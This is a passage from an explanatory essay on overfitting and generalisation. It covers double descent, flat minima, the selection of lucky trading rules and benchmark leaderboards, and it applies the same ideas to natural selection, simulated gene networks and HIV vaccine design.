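If the model has a second feature, which is 1 in both examples, infinitely many pairs of weights fit the wrong label exactly. The pair with the smallest sum of squares is about 0.10 and 0.99, which gives an error of only 1.09 on the new example. The error is smaller because fitting the wrong label no longer requires a huge weight.

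In linear models like this one, gradient descent automatically finds the smallest solution if all weights start at zero. Belkin and colleagues saw the same effect when they fitted curves to ten points. The overall size of the weights fell from about 695 with 40 features to 159 with 4,000, and the larger model drew a smoother curve.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that double descent is not peculiar to neural networks, and traces it back to at least 1989. On this account, a model can be extremely flexible and still predict well if it has a mild preference for simple solutions. Wilson's example is a polynomial with powers up to 15 and a penalty that grows with the power. It uses high powers only when they are needed to fit the data, and it predicted at least as well as a quadratic or an unpenalised polynomial on both simple and complicated problems.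 In a large network, the preference may arise because simple solutions take up much more of the space of possible weights, so training is more likely to find one.

Frank describes two further explanations that complement this one. The first is that a model at the threshold needs all its capacity to fit the data exactly, so it has none left to separate pattern from noise. The second is that errors build up in directions in which the training examples hardly vary, and these errors make predictions worse when new examples vary more in those directions. The feature that went from 0.1 to 1 is a small example of this.

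These explanations are exact for linear models but incomplete for deep networks, for which *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) says a full theory is still missing. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) trained image classifiers on data with 20 percent random labels and found a peak in the test loss of individual networks. Averaging the predictions of several networks removed the peak. This suggests that most of the peak is variance, since networks at the threshold make different errors, which partly cancel out.

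Engineers rarely run into the peak. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that common precautions such as early stopping remove it, and that it generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size. Many language models also have too few weights to fit all their training text exactly, so they never reach the threshold. Double descent matters more as a counterexample to the old advice, because it shows that a model can fit its training data perfectly without overfitting.

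### Do flat minima generalise better?

When many solutions fit the training data equally well, flatness is one possible sign of which ones will work on new data. Small changes to the weights barely raise the loss at a flat minimum but raise it a lot at a sharp one.

*Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019) gives an intuitive reason why flatness might help generalization. A small change to a classifier's weights slightly moves the boundaries it draws between categories. At a sharp minimum, the boundaries run close to training examples, so a small shift puts some of them on the wrong side. At a flat minimum, the boundaries leave a wide margin around the training examples, so new examples can differ a little from them and still fall on the right side.

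Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, objected that a network's sharpness can change without affecting how well it generalises. Suppose a unit multiplies its input by b, replaces any negative result with zero, then multiplies by a. Setting a = 0.1 and b = 10 gives the same output for every input as setting both to 1, but the curvature of the loss with respect to a is 100 times as large. The two networks make identical predictions, so they generalise equally well despite the difference in sharpness. Increasing b further and reducing a to match can make the network look as sharp as one likes.

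This rules out the simplest definitions of flatness, but flatness may still be informative. Nothing in ordinary training favours rescaling weights in this way, and measures that correct for scale tend to correlate with generalisation. Wilson adds that flat solutions need less precise weights, so they take less space to store, and there are mathematical guarantees that a compressible model with a low training error will generalise. But exceptions are easy to produce. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) found both sharp and flat models that generalised perfectly on artificial tasks. Flatness can therefore help predict how a model will do on new data, but it is a poor substitute for testing the model.

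### The best of many worthless candidates

Even very simple models can overfit if there are enough to choose from. Suppose 1,000 candidates each have a true value of zero, and their scores are pure luck, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The best one scores about 3.2 on average. A single worthless candidate would do that well only about once in 1,500 tries, so anyone who sees only the winner will find it hard to believe that its score was luck.

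For a large number of independent candidates, N, the expected best score is approximately

0.42 × z(1 − 1/N) + 0.58 × z(1 − 1/(2.718 × N))

where z(p) is the score that a single candidate stays below with probability p. This gives 1.57 for ten candidates and about 4.9 for a million. The best score grows slowly, but even ten tries are enough to make a worthless candidate look promising.

### Trading rules that worked in the past

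Investors often judge a trading rule by a backtest, a simulation of how much money it would have made in the past. The usual score is the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a risk-free investment, divided by the standard deviation of returns. A worthless rule has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but its measured annual ratio over y years varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1/√y.

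Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2013), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculated how high a Sharpe ratio the best of many worthless trading rules would reach by chance. The best of 45 such rules is, on average, about 2.24 standard deviations above zero. With five years of data, one standard deviation is 0.45, so the best rule has a Sharpe ratio of about 1, roughly twice the long-run figure for the American stock market. With only two years of data, seven rules are enough to produce a ratio that high.

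They also generated 1,000 days of random prices and tried 8,800 versions of a monthly trading rule, varying when to trade, how long to hold, how large a loss to accept and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A standard test, which treated it as the only rule tried, gave a probability of under 1 percent that its true ratio was zero or less.

An overfitted rule can also do worse than a random one. If prices tend to return to a long-run level, a rule that looks good because it profited from an unusual rise will probably lose money in the fall that follows. In simulations of such prices, the rules with the best backtests had the worst results afterwards.

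Bailey and colleagues suspected that a large proportion of published backtests were misleading. McLean and Pontiff, in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), tracked 97 published predictors of which stocks would do better than others. In the original studies' data, buying the favoured stocks and betting against the others earned an average of 0.58 percent a month. Returns were 26 percent lower between the end of those data and publication, and 58 percent lower after publication.

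The two dates help separate overfitting from competition. Luck stops contributing to returns when the original data end, whether or not anyone has read the study, while traders can compete a profit away only once they know about it. Some traders probably heard of the findings before publication, so the 26 percent fall is an upper limit for the effect of overfitting, and the further 32 percentage points are a lower limit for the effect of publication. Returns also fell further for predictors that were cheaper to trade on, as expected from competition. A predictor that fades because of competition may have been genuine, since the market changed after its discovery.

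Chen and Zimmermann (2022), in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, put the share due to luck at only 10 to 15 percent of the original returns. Their simplest estimate of a predictor's true strength is

true strength ≈ (1 − 1/(1 + σ²)) × measured strength

Both strengths are in units of the measurement's standard error, and σ is the spread of true strengths among all the ideas that researchers tried. If σ is zero, as in Bailey and colleagues' examples, every idea is worthless and the estimate is zero however well the winner scored. The published predictors include far more very strong results than luck could produce, which implies a σ of about 3 and a reduction of only 10 percent.

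Even a blind search can therefore succeed if many of the candidates have real predictive power. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, searched 29,000 accounting ratios for any that had predicted returns, without asking why they should. The ratios they found kept 51 percent of their returns after the original period, compared with 53 percent for predictors from peer-reviewed journals. Having a good economic explanation for a predictor evidently did little to help its returns last.

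Stock predictors may be unusually reliable, though. Chen and Zimmermann warn that attempts to forecast the return of the whole market look much worse. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* (2021) found that more recently published predictors lost more of their performance after publication. Stronger competition and more overfitting could each explain that trend.

### Benchmarks for AI models

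AI researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are shared sets of test tasks. They keep the designs that score well and drop the others. After years of this, the test has influenced which designs remain, even though the models do not learn directly from its answers, so it no longer counts as new data.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) measured how accurately existing models classified new photographs. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and researchers had competed on it for almost a decade. For the new test, they collected 10,000 photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points for most models. The top model's accuracy fell from 82.9 to 72.2 percent, and the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning popular, fell from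 56.5 to 44.0 percent.

The ranking barely changed, however. Accuracy on the new photographs closely followed a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Each point gained on the old test corresponded to 1.11 points on the new one. If researchers had been fitting their designs to the old test, its later gains would have been smaller on the new one. The drop in accuracy more likely occurred because the new photographs were slightly harder. When Recht and colleagues used only the easiest of the photographs they had collected, accuracy returned almost to its old level. The models had not overfitted the old test, but they were surprisingly sensitive to how people had chosen the photographs.

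The size of the test helps explain why years of selection did so little harm. ImageNet researchers usually test on 50,000 photographs, so luck changes the score of a model with 75 percent accuracy by about 0.2 points. The best of 1,000 equally good models would gain about 0.6 points by luck. On a benchmark with 100 questions, the same selection could add about 14 points.

Language models face a further problem called contamination. Their training text comes largely from the internet, so it may include the test questions and answers. In 2025 Mislav Balunović and colleagues found strong signs of contamination in results on a 2024 mathematics competition, although the best models also did well on newer competitions. The same year, Shanchao Liang and colleagues gave models only the description of a software bug and asked which file contained it. Their accuracy reached 76 percent for projects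 in a popular benchmark, but at most 53 percent for other projects. Contamination can inflate scores on old questions considerably, but it cannot explain results such as the new algorithms for the Fourier transform, because nobody had written them down before.

Some leaderboards don't use fixed questions. On Chatbot Arena, visitors ask whatever they like, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could test many versions in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The researchers also submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them.

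How much a company gains from this is disputed. In one passage, Singh and colleagues reported a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions, and in another, about 50 points from 20 versions. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejected the larger figure as unrelated to real Arena scores. Another critique, *Feedback on Figure 7*, simulated 50 identical submissions and found negligible differences.

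The margins of error in the experiment were about 20 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 10 points. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical models would gain roughly 20 points by luck, or roughly 10 with four times as many votes. A gain of 100 points from luck alone is implausible, but 20 points can move a model past several close rivals. Companies can gain more if their versions really differ. Two such versions in a second experiment scored 1,059 and 1,097.

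Private testing also gives companies more of the visitors' questions to train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in their training mixture from zero to 70 percent, the win rate on a test with similar questions rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with little benefit on other tasks. Because this improvement did not come from luck, it should last as long as visitors keep asking the same kinds of questions. It is still overfitting if people read the score as a measure of general ability.

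LMArena's operators disagree, and The Decoder quotes them as saying that it is good if testing helps models satisfy millions of people's preferences. Many of the researchers who criticised the leaderboard work for Cohere, whose models compete on it, but it is hard to dismiss the evidence from the identical copies for that reason.

### Protections and how they fail

The most direct protection is to hold some data back, choose a model with the rest, and use the held-out data for a single test. This stops working once people test repeatedly on the same data and keep the best result. If 5 percent of worthless trading rules pass a test by luck, someone who tries 20 such rules can expect one to pass. Held-out data also can't reveal weaknesses that appear only in conditions missing from the whole sample. In the earlier example of the wet and dry years, setting aside a few wet years would not have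 exposed P's weakness in a drought.

Future data are a safer test of a trading rule, because nobody can have fitted the rule to them. Bailey and colleagues praise Leinweber and Sisk, who presented an investment strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results on new data six months later. Few investors want to wait that long, and the new period may be unusual.

Early stopping ends training when the error on held-out data starts to rise, before the network has learned much of the noise. It can fail in the same ways as any other use of held-out data. When double descent occurs during training, early stopping can also end training at the first rise in error and miss the second fall.

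Another method adds a penalty for large weights to the training error. Both this and early stopping are forms of regularisation, which means anything that biases a search towards simpler or more stable solutions. In the example with one feature and a wrong label, the model could minimise

(0.1 × w − 1)² + 0.1 × w²

where w is the weight. The best weight is then 0.91 instead of 10, so the answer on the new example is wrong by 0.91. But if the label had been correct and the true weight really was 10, the penalty would have caused an error of about 9. A penalty is a guess about what the truth looks like, and it helps only when that guess is roughly right. Engineers usually set its strength by trying several values on held-out data, which brings back the problem of repeated testing.

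The remaining protection is to demand a higher score after more trials. The simplest correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of trials. For 1,000 trials and an overall error rate of 5 percent, a candidate has to score about 3.9 standard deviations above zero. This correction requires an accurate count of trials, but researchers seldom report their failed attempts or know how many their colleagues made. The count is also ambiguous when many trials are slight variations on one idea, because a thousand near-copies offer far fewer chances of a lucky result than a thousand independent rules.

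A strict correction also rejects real discoveries. Campbell Harvey and colleagues argued in 2016 that a new stock predictor's estimated effect should be about 3 standard errors from zero, instead of the usual 2. Chen and Zimmermann simulated predictors from Harvey and colleagues' own statistical model and found that 81 percent of those between the two thresholds were real.

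## Overfitting by natural selection

Natural selection has no held-out data and no list of failed trials, so it lacks most of the statistician's protections against overfitting. The vocabulary of overfitting still applies, with the environments a lineage has lived through as the training data and those it has yet to meet as the test data.

A statistical model can predict new data well when they share a pattern with the data it was fitted to. Natural selection could likewise prepare organisms for an environment they have never met, if that environment shares a pattern with past ones. *Evolutionary Connectionism* (Watson, Mills and colleagues, 2015) describes the usual reason for doubting this, which is that selection acts only on benefits that have already occurred.

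### Selection as Bayesian updating

Part of the comparison between evolution and learning is exact. Biologists often describe selection with the replicator equation:

new share of a type = old share × fitness / average fitness

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, has the same form:

new probability of a hypothesis = old probability × likelihood / average likelihood

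In Bayes' rule, the likelihood is the probability that the hypothesis gave to what happened. *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (Harper, 2009) matched the replicator equation to Bayes' rule term by term, and *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) independently made the same observation.

The earlier example of wet and dry years shows the match. If P and Q each start with half the population, ten wet years raise P's share to 79 percent. A statistician who began with even odds between two hypotheses and saw ten observations that each favoured the first by 1.20 to 1.05 would also reach 79 percent. One dry year would then lower either figure to 73 percent.

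Iacovacci (2026) points out in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* that the equivalence between the replicator equation and Bayes' theorem holds only for selection without mutation in an infinite population. Mutation creates new types, whereas Bayes' theorem cannot raise a hypothesis's probability from zero. The replicator equation is also broader, because a type's fitness can depend on how common the other types are, while a likelihood does not depend on the probabilities of rival hypotheses.

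Many other things follow the same equation, including some that don't learn. If several savings accounts earn different interest rates, each account's share of the total changes in exactly this way. The equivalence lets biologists use theorems from statistics, but it doesn't determine whether a population will overfit. That depends on which types are available and which environments the population has sampled.

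### Gene networks that memorise

Kouvaris and colleagues looked for overfitting in simulated organisms whose development could evolve. Each adult was an insect-like pattern with four parts, such as antennae and front wings. Each part had two useful forms, present or absent. An embryo developed into an adult through a network of genes that switched one another on and off. Mutations could change the embryo's starting state or, much more slowly, the connections between genes. The simulation kept a mutation only if it made the adult match the current target better.

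The family had eight targets, and the researchers used three of them in turn for training. To see what a network had learned, they froze its connections, gave it 5,000 random embryos and recorded which adults developed. This tests what kind of variation a lineage can produce for future selection to act on, which matters more here than the fitness of any one adult.

| Training conditions | Adults that the evolved networks produced |
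|---|---|
| Target changes every 2 generations | A single compromise that matches none of the three targets |
| Every 40,000 generations | All three targets, and occasionally three unseen members of the family |
| Every 2 million generations | The first two targets only |
| Every 4 million generations | The first target only |
| Every 20,000 generations, with noise or a cost on strong connections | Mostly the old targets, but unseen members more often |
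| Every 20,000 generations, with a cost that favours few connections | The whole family |

When targets changed every other generation, the best response was the one that suited their average. When they changed very slowly, development became so fixed on the first target that the networks could no longer respond to the next one. Kouvaris and colleagues call this underfitting, but it looks more like a trapped search, because the networks did badly on a target that selection was rewarding at the time.

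Overfitting appeared at intermediate speeds. The match to the three old targets improved throughout the simulation, while the match to the whole family improved and then got worse. Noise in the targets only delayed the decline. A penalty proportional to the square of each connection's strength prevented it, and a penalty proportional to the strength itself reduced the error on the whole family to zero.

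The small number of targets explains why networks pick up false patterns. Across the whole family, any two parts match (both present or both absent) in exactly half the members. With three targets an even split is impossible, so every pair of parts matches either too often or too rarely. A network that records this imbalance will tend not to produce the combinations missing from the targets. The features within a part, by contrast, are present or absent together in every target, so selection favours strong connections between them.

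A squared penalty has little effect on weak connections. A connection with a strength of 0.1 has a penalty of only 0.01, so accidental connections can survive. Under the linear rule its penalty is 0.1, which can exceed its small benefit, and selection then removes it. The strong connections within each part remain because their benefits exceed their penalties.

This generalisation also sped up adaptation. The researchers kept the connections fixed and let the embryos evolve towards each of the eight targets. Networks that had evolved with noise or a cost adapted faster than the others, and those with few connections adapted fastest.

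The fitness penalty that favoured few connections worked so well because the four parts were independent. It also had to be about the right size, since networks learned the whole family at a penalty of 0.22 and nothing at 0.4. The simulation shows that selection can produce organisms prepared for unseen environments without foresight, but not that the fitness penalty for making regulatory proteins in real cells falls in the useful range.

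### Why the most complex organisms can lose

A built-in penalty for complexity may not be necessary. In *Fitness and Overfitness*, Rappeport and Nitzan (2025) simulated competition between simple and complex organisms with no such penalty. Each type of organism was a rule that turned environmental cues, such as temperature, into a response. A rule's complexity was the number of adjustable parameters it used, up to nine in the main simulations, and the environment's complexity was the number the ideal rule used. Each complexity class contained 2,000 random rules, and there were no mutations.

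In any single generation, the fittest individual usually belonged to the most complex class. Over 1,000 generations, however, the class whose complexity matched the environment's typically took over. The complex winners of a single generation had mostly fitted that generation's cues and random noise, and they did worse in the next.

Rappeport and Nitzan explain the result with a quantity from Bayesian statistics called the Occam factor:

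growth of a class = fitness of its best member × Occam factor

The Occam factor is the best member's share of its class before selection, divided by its share afterwards. It is small when a class has to change a lot to favour its current best member. Suppose a simple class has two equally common types, with fitnesses of 0.80 and 0.70, and a complex class has ten equally common types, one with a fitness of 0.95 and nine with 0.60.

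| | Simple class | Complex class |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness of best member | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Best member's share of the class before selection | 50% | 10% |
| Best member's share afterwards | 53.3% | 15.0% |
| Occam factor | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Growth of the class | 0.75 | 0.635 |

The complex class has the fittest individual but grows more slowly. If the same individual stayed the fittest, its share of the class would approach 100 percent, the Occam factor would rise to 1 and the complex class would win. The complex class keeps losing only if a different member is the fittest each generation.

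The Occam factor describes this process and is not a separate force. The growth of a class is the average fitness of its members, and the formula splits that average into two parts. The type with the highest average log fitness wins in the long run, so we need to explain why that type is seldom in the most complex class, even though a complex rule could imitate a simple one by setting its extra numbers to almost zero.

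Part of the answer is that 2,000 random rules cover a large space thinly. Suppose each number in a rule has a 1 in 4 chance of being close enough to its ideal value. With five numbers, about two of the 2,000 rules will have all of them right. With nine numbers, the chance that any rule has them all right is below 1 percent. Rappeport and Nitzan found that larger populations matched the environment's complexity more reliably, as one would expect if finding a good rule is part of the difficulty. Mutation might also help complex types by letting them improve a rule that is nearly right.

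Simple types also had a temporary advantage at the start, because their average fitness was higher before selection picked out the best members of each class. When the researchers replaced the ideal rule every 50 generations, this early phase kept repeating and simple types stayed ahead. A complicated environment favours complexity while a rapidly changing one works against it, so biologists who don't distinguish the two could miss both effects. The results were similar for polynomials and small neural networks, although for the networks the match between organism and environment was only a rough trend.

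### When individuals meet different conditions

Rappeport and Nitzan gave every member of the population the same cue in each generation. In nature, individuals of the same generation often live in different conditions. Ferretti, Kardar and Murugan (2025), in *Learning to generalize in evolution through annealed population heterogeneity*, argue that this variety can favour generalists.

The starting point is a small machine learning problem in which each environment has four features. Their average values are (2, 5, 0, 0) in one training environment, (2, 0, 5, 0) in another and (2, 0, 0, 5) in the test. The first feature is weak but present in every environment, while the strong signal is in a different feature each time. A type assigns a number to each feature, and the squares of its four numbers must add up to 1, so putting more weight on one feature leaves less for the others. Its score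 is the sum of each number multiplied by the value of the corresponding feature.

| Type | Training 1 | Training 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the average of the training environments | 4.06 | 4.06 | 0.98 |
| Uses only the second feature | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses only the first feature | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The average of the training environments is (2, 2.5, 2.5, 0), with a length of √16.5, or 4.06. A type that follows this average does twice as well in training as the type that uses only the first feature, but half as well in the test.

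In the evolutionary model, each individual draws new conditions at random every generation. Its offspring number then varies more if its type is a specialist, which adds to genetic drift. When selection is strong compared with mutation, a population of N individuals drifts roughly as if its size were

N / (1 + V/f²)

where f is the average fitness of its members across conditions and V is the variance. For example, if a type's fitness is equally likely to be 1.5 or 0.5, f is 1 and V is 0.25, so 128 individuals of that type drift like 102. A smaller population behaves like a hotter search, as described earlier. Populations of specialists therefore wander off more easily, while populations of generalists tend to stay where they are.

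In simulations with 128 individuals, this effect produced clearly more generalists than evolved in averaged conditions. It was largest at intermediate population sizes. Ferretti and colleagues' equations also contain a direct penalty on variable types, but it is only about V/(Nf²), or 0.2 percent in this example. The penalty is far larger if all individuals share the same good and bad years. The variable type's long-run growth factor is then √(1.5 × 0.5), or about 0.87 per generation, which is a 13 percent disadvantage at any population size.

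The mechanism works under fairly narrow conditions. Types must differ little in average fitness, mutations must be rare, and individuals must not inherit their parents' surroundings. There must also be a trade-off in which the types with the highest average fitness vary most. Without this trade-off, the fittest types would already be the best generalists.

The small problem also shows that a penalty on variance can miss a type that depends on features that will disappear. The penalty counts against the type that uses only the second feature, because it scores 5 and 0, but not against the type that follows the average, which scores 4.06 in both training environments. Two environments are too few to reveal that this second type depends on such features. A third training environment with the strong signal somewhere else would reveal this by making its scores uneven.

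### Do larger gene networks generalise better?

In Rappeport and Nitzan's model, complexity beyond what the environment requires is a handicap. Frank argues nearly the opposite, that extra complexity can help. Large neural networks can predict better than medium-sized ones, a pattern called double descent, and Frank expects gene networks to behave the same way because natural selection is also a learning algorithm. In this view, the connections between genes correspond to a neural network's adjustable parameters. When a lineage has many more connections than it needs to fit its past environments, many settings of those connections do equally well, and selection tends to find the simple, general ones.

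Frank predicts that organisms should generalise better when their gene regulation has more adjustable parts, so yeast should do better than bacteria, and animals and other multicellular organisms better than yeast. He also predicts that old regulatory circuits should generalise better than recent ones, because a large network can go through a phase of memorising before it reaches a general solution. The article contains no new data, so it does not test these predictions.

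Some of the tests would be hard to interpret. Old circuits might generalise well simply because lineages whose circuits failed in new conditions died out. If animals generalised better than bacteria, network size would be only one possible explanation, because the two also differ in population size, lifespan and how much their bodies shield their cells from the surroundings.

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* notes that the number of adjustable values may be a poor measure of a network's complexity. A large network can compute a simple function, and Wilson observes that larger models are often more compressible than smaller ones that fit the data equally well. Extra connections may therefore help only if the search uses them to find simple solutions, and natural selection may not search the way gradient descent does.

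In several studies, researchers replaced gradient descent with guessing, drawing random weights until a network fit all its training examples. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, did this with 16 images of handwritten zeros and sevens. The guessed networks classified about 83 percent of new images correctly, compared with 96 percent for networks trained by gradient descent from a suitable starting point. Making the networks wider improved the trained ones but barely changed the guessed ones, while making them deeper made both kinds worse.

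*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proved that guessing generalises worse as networks become wider and better as they become deeper. The disagreement about depth suggests that the effect depends heavily on the details of the network and the task. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) found that the advantage of gradient learning over guessing generally shrinks as training data grows.

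Natural selection falls somewhere between these two methods. It builds on what it already has, and populations respond to the slope of fitness, but its mutations are random. The benefit of size in neural networks therefore may or may not carry over to evolution. Kouvaris and colleagues' results give some reason for doubt, because their networks had many more connections than targets to remember and still overfitted when there was no penalty on connections. But they did not vary the number of genes, so a much larger network might have done better.

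Frank disagrees with Rappeport and Nitzan less than it seems, because they describe different situations. Rappeport and Nitzan's organisms had at most nine adjustable parameters and met about 1,000 cues, while Frank's argument applies to organisms with more adjustable parameters than experiences. The models also differ in how types arise. In one, selection sorts a fixed set of random rules. In the other, a network keeps adjusting and may drift towards the simpler of many equally good solutions.

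Researchers could evolve simulated gene networks of many sizes in the same few training environments, with mutation and no cost on connections, and then test them in new environments from the same family. The networks would have to range from too small to fit the training environments to many times larger than necessary. If Frank is right, performance in the new environments should get worse and then improve again as networks grow. If Rappeport and Nitzan's result extends to large networks, performance should get worse and stay worse. Repeating the experiment with randomly sampled networks would show whether any recovery came from the way mutation and selection search.

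Even with a clear result, biologists could not say whether yeast or humans have more regulatory connections than they need, because nobody knows how many independent challenges a real lineage has faced. Selection over a million similar winters may give a population little more information than selection over a hundred.

### Survival of the flattest

At high mutation rates, a type that replicates slowly but tolerates mutations can beat a faster type that most mutations kill. Biologists call this survival of the flattest, because the robust type sits on a broad, low hill in the fitness landscape and the fast one on a sharp peak.

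Suppose the fast type has two offspring per generation and 80 percent of mutations are lethal to it. The robust type has 1.6 offspring, and only 20 percent of mutations kill it. All other mutations are harmless. If each offspring carries U new mutations on average, the surviving offspring per parent are

fast type: 2.0 × e^(−0.8U)

robust type: 1.6 × e^(−0.2U)

The fast type wins 1.85 to 1.57 at U = 0.1 but loses 0.90 to 1.31 at U = 1. The two types are equal at U ≈ 0.37.

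Claus Wilke and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2001 with digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves with errors. *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms* describes how they evolved pairs of organisms from a common ancestor, one at a high mutation rate and one at a low rate, and made them compete. The organisms that evolved at the high rate replicated more slowly but won once mutations were frequent enough. *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses* reports a similar reversal between two populations of a virus that infects livestock. The faster population won under normal conditions, but the more robust one won when the researchers added chemicals that cause mutations.

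The parallel with flat minima in neural networks is close, but these experiments provide little evidence about overfitting. The robust types tolerated changes in their own genes, but nobody tested them in new environments. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest, and natural selection* adds that the flattest type is still the fittest when mutation is frequent, because surviving mutation is part of fitness. Selection favors robustness because it helps immediately. Whether it also helps in an unfamiliar environment depends on whether that environment disturbs an organism in the way a mutation does. Ferretti and colleagues' simulations offer some support for the idea that it does help, since their generalist types also tended to occupy flatter parts of the fitness landscape, but that link came from how the landscape was structured.

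### Are specialists dead ends?

Specialised species look like candidates for overfitting. Koalas eat almost nothing but eucalyptus and would presumably do badly without it. If specialists regularly died out when conditions changed, the fossil record should show it.

There is some fossil evidence that specialist species are more prone to extinction than generalists. *Are specialists at risk under environmental change?* reviewed fossil studies and found that specialist species were shorter-lived in 10 of 16. In four of six studies of major extinctions, specialists survived less often. Exceptions were more common among species with specialised habitats.

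Studies of living species disagree about whether generalists or specialists split into new species faster. *Generalist species drive microbial dispersion and evolution* estimated that generalist microbes split 19 times as fast as specialists. *Ecological and evolutionary processes involved in shaping microbial habitat generalists and specialists*, which sampled city parks, found that specialists split faster and died out less often. Both used a statistical model that estimates rates of speciation and extinction from a family tree. Daniel Rabosky and Emma Goldberg showed in 2015 that this model often finds a difference where none exists. *Niche breadth specialization impacts ecological and evolutionary adaptation following environmental change* allowed the rates to vary for other reasons, and found no link between them and how narrow a range of acidity a microbe tolerated.

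Even a clear pattern of extinction among specialists would not prove overfitting. Specialists often have small ranges and small populations, which themselves raise the risk of extinction. A lineage may also become specialised without gaining anything in return, because once selection stops maintaining an ability, mutations can destroy it without immediate harm.

Lenski's bacteria make it possible to separate these causes, because they lived on glucose for decades and lost some of their ability to grow on other foods. Cooper (2014), in *The Origins of Specialization*, recounts that separate populations suffered similar losses early on. This suggested that the mutations that helped on glucose did harm elsewhere, which would be overfitting. But Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, tested the bacteria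 on more foods after 50,000 generations and concluded that most of the narrowing came from neutral mutations accumulating. Some populations had improved on foods they had not encountered.

This distinction affects the remedy. A penalty on complexity might limit overfitting, but it would speed up the loss of unused abilities, because losing them would reduce the penalty. Occasional exposure to other foods would help against both.

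### Training antibodies on a changing virus

Antibodies provide a better test, because researchers can choose the training environments and measure performance in new ones within months. After an infection or vaccination, immune cells called B cells mutate the genes for their antibodies and compete to bind foreign molecules called antigens. The cells that bind best multiply. This is natural selection inside one body, with the antigens as its training data.

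HIV makes overfitting easy because its surface varies enormously between strains. Ordinary vaccine candidates mostly produce antibodies that work only against the strain in the vaccine, or against none. A few infected people develop broadly neutralising antibodies, which block many strains by attaching to parts of the virus that hardly change. These antibodies usually take years to appear, and the B cells that could produce them are rare and bind the virus poorly at first.

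Mixing several strains in one vaccine to widen the training data can make the task too hard. According to *Roadmap on biology in time varying environments*, simulations suggest that B cells tend to die out if they meet very different antigens at once, because hardly any bind well enough to survive. If the antigens are too similar, many cells succeed quickly and the process ends before they have acquired the mutations they need. Presenting different antigens one after another worked better in these simulations.

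*Hierarchical sequence-affinity landscapes shape the evolution of breadth* suggests a reason. In the influenza antibody it measured, the mutations that allowed binding to new strains depended on earlier mutations that had improved binding to older ones. Exposure to a sequence of strains can select for each set of mutations in turn. The search for breadth can therefore become trapped as well as overfitted, and a good vaccine schedule has to prevent both.

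*HIV-1 immunogens and strategies to drive antibody responses towards neutralization breadth* describes early experiments in which rabbits received HIV proteins from three distant branches of the virus, either together or in sequence. Neither schedule broadened the antibody response, possibly because the proteins differed too much.

More carefully designed sequences of antigens have since worked in macaques. *Engineering Antibody Evolution* (Bull and Burnett, 2026) reviews three studies published that year. Each began with an antigen that the rare B cells could already bind, then used different antigens to guide those cells' descendants towards binding the natural virus, and finished with a mixture of natural variants. In one study, the first antigen had twenty engineered mutations, and later antigens each had fewer than the one before.

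In two of the studies, the animals' blood neutralised between 20 and 70 percent of the HIV strains tested, and more than half on average. In the third, just over a quarter of the animals reached 50 percent. These are real gains in generalisation, because the strains tested were not in the vaccine. The best antibodies still fell short of the best natural human ones, and the animals needed more than five boosters over periods of 36 weeks to two years.

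The studies were not designed to compare a sequence of antigens with the same antigens given all at once, so they do not isolate the effect of the order. The researchers also knew which parts of the virus stay the same and chose antigens that guided the immune response toward those parts. The macaque results therefore show that a well-chosen series of environments can produce generalists, but not how often such a series occurs in nature. Human trials of the starting antigens from two of the studies are under way.

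## When the score is a stand-in for the goal

The researchers who vaccinated macaques against HIV ultimately want fewer people to become infected. As a proxy, they used a score that is easier to measure, the share of HIV strains that an animal's blood neutralised in the laboratory. Testing more strains would make the score more precise, but even testing every strain would not show whether vaccinated people catch HIV less often.

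More data usually reduces overfitting, but when the score is a poor stand-in for the goal, more data can make the wrong choice more likely. Suppose a school wants its pupils to write well but uses a grammar test to compare teaching methods. Pupils who drill grammar average 80 on the test and 50 for their writing, while pupils who write essays average 75 on the test and 70 for their writing. Test scores within each group have a standard deviation of 15. If the school tries each method on ten pupils and picks the one with the higher average test score, it will choose the drills about 77 percent of the time. With 1,000 pupils per method, it will choose the drills practically every time.

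More data therefore makes the outcome worse. The school has not overfitted, because new pupils who did the same drills would score just as well on the same test.

### One phenomenon or two?

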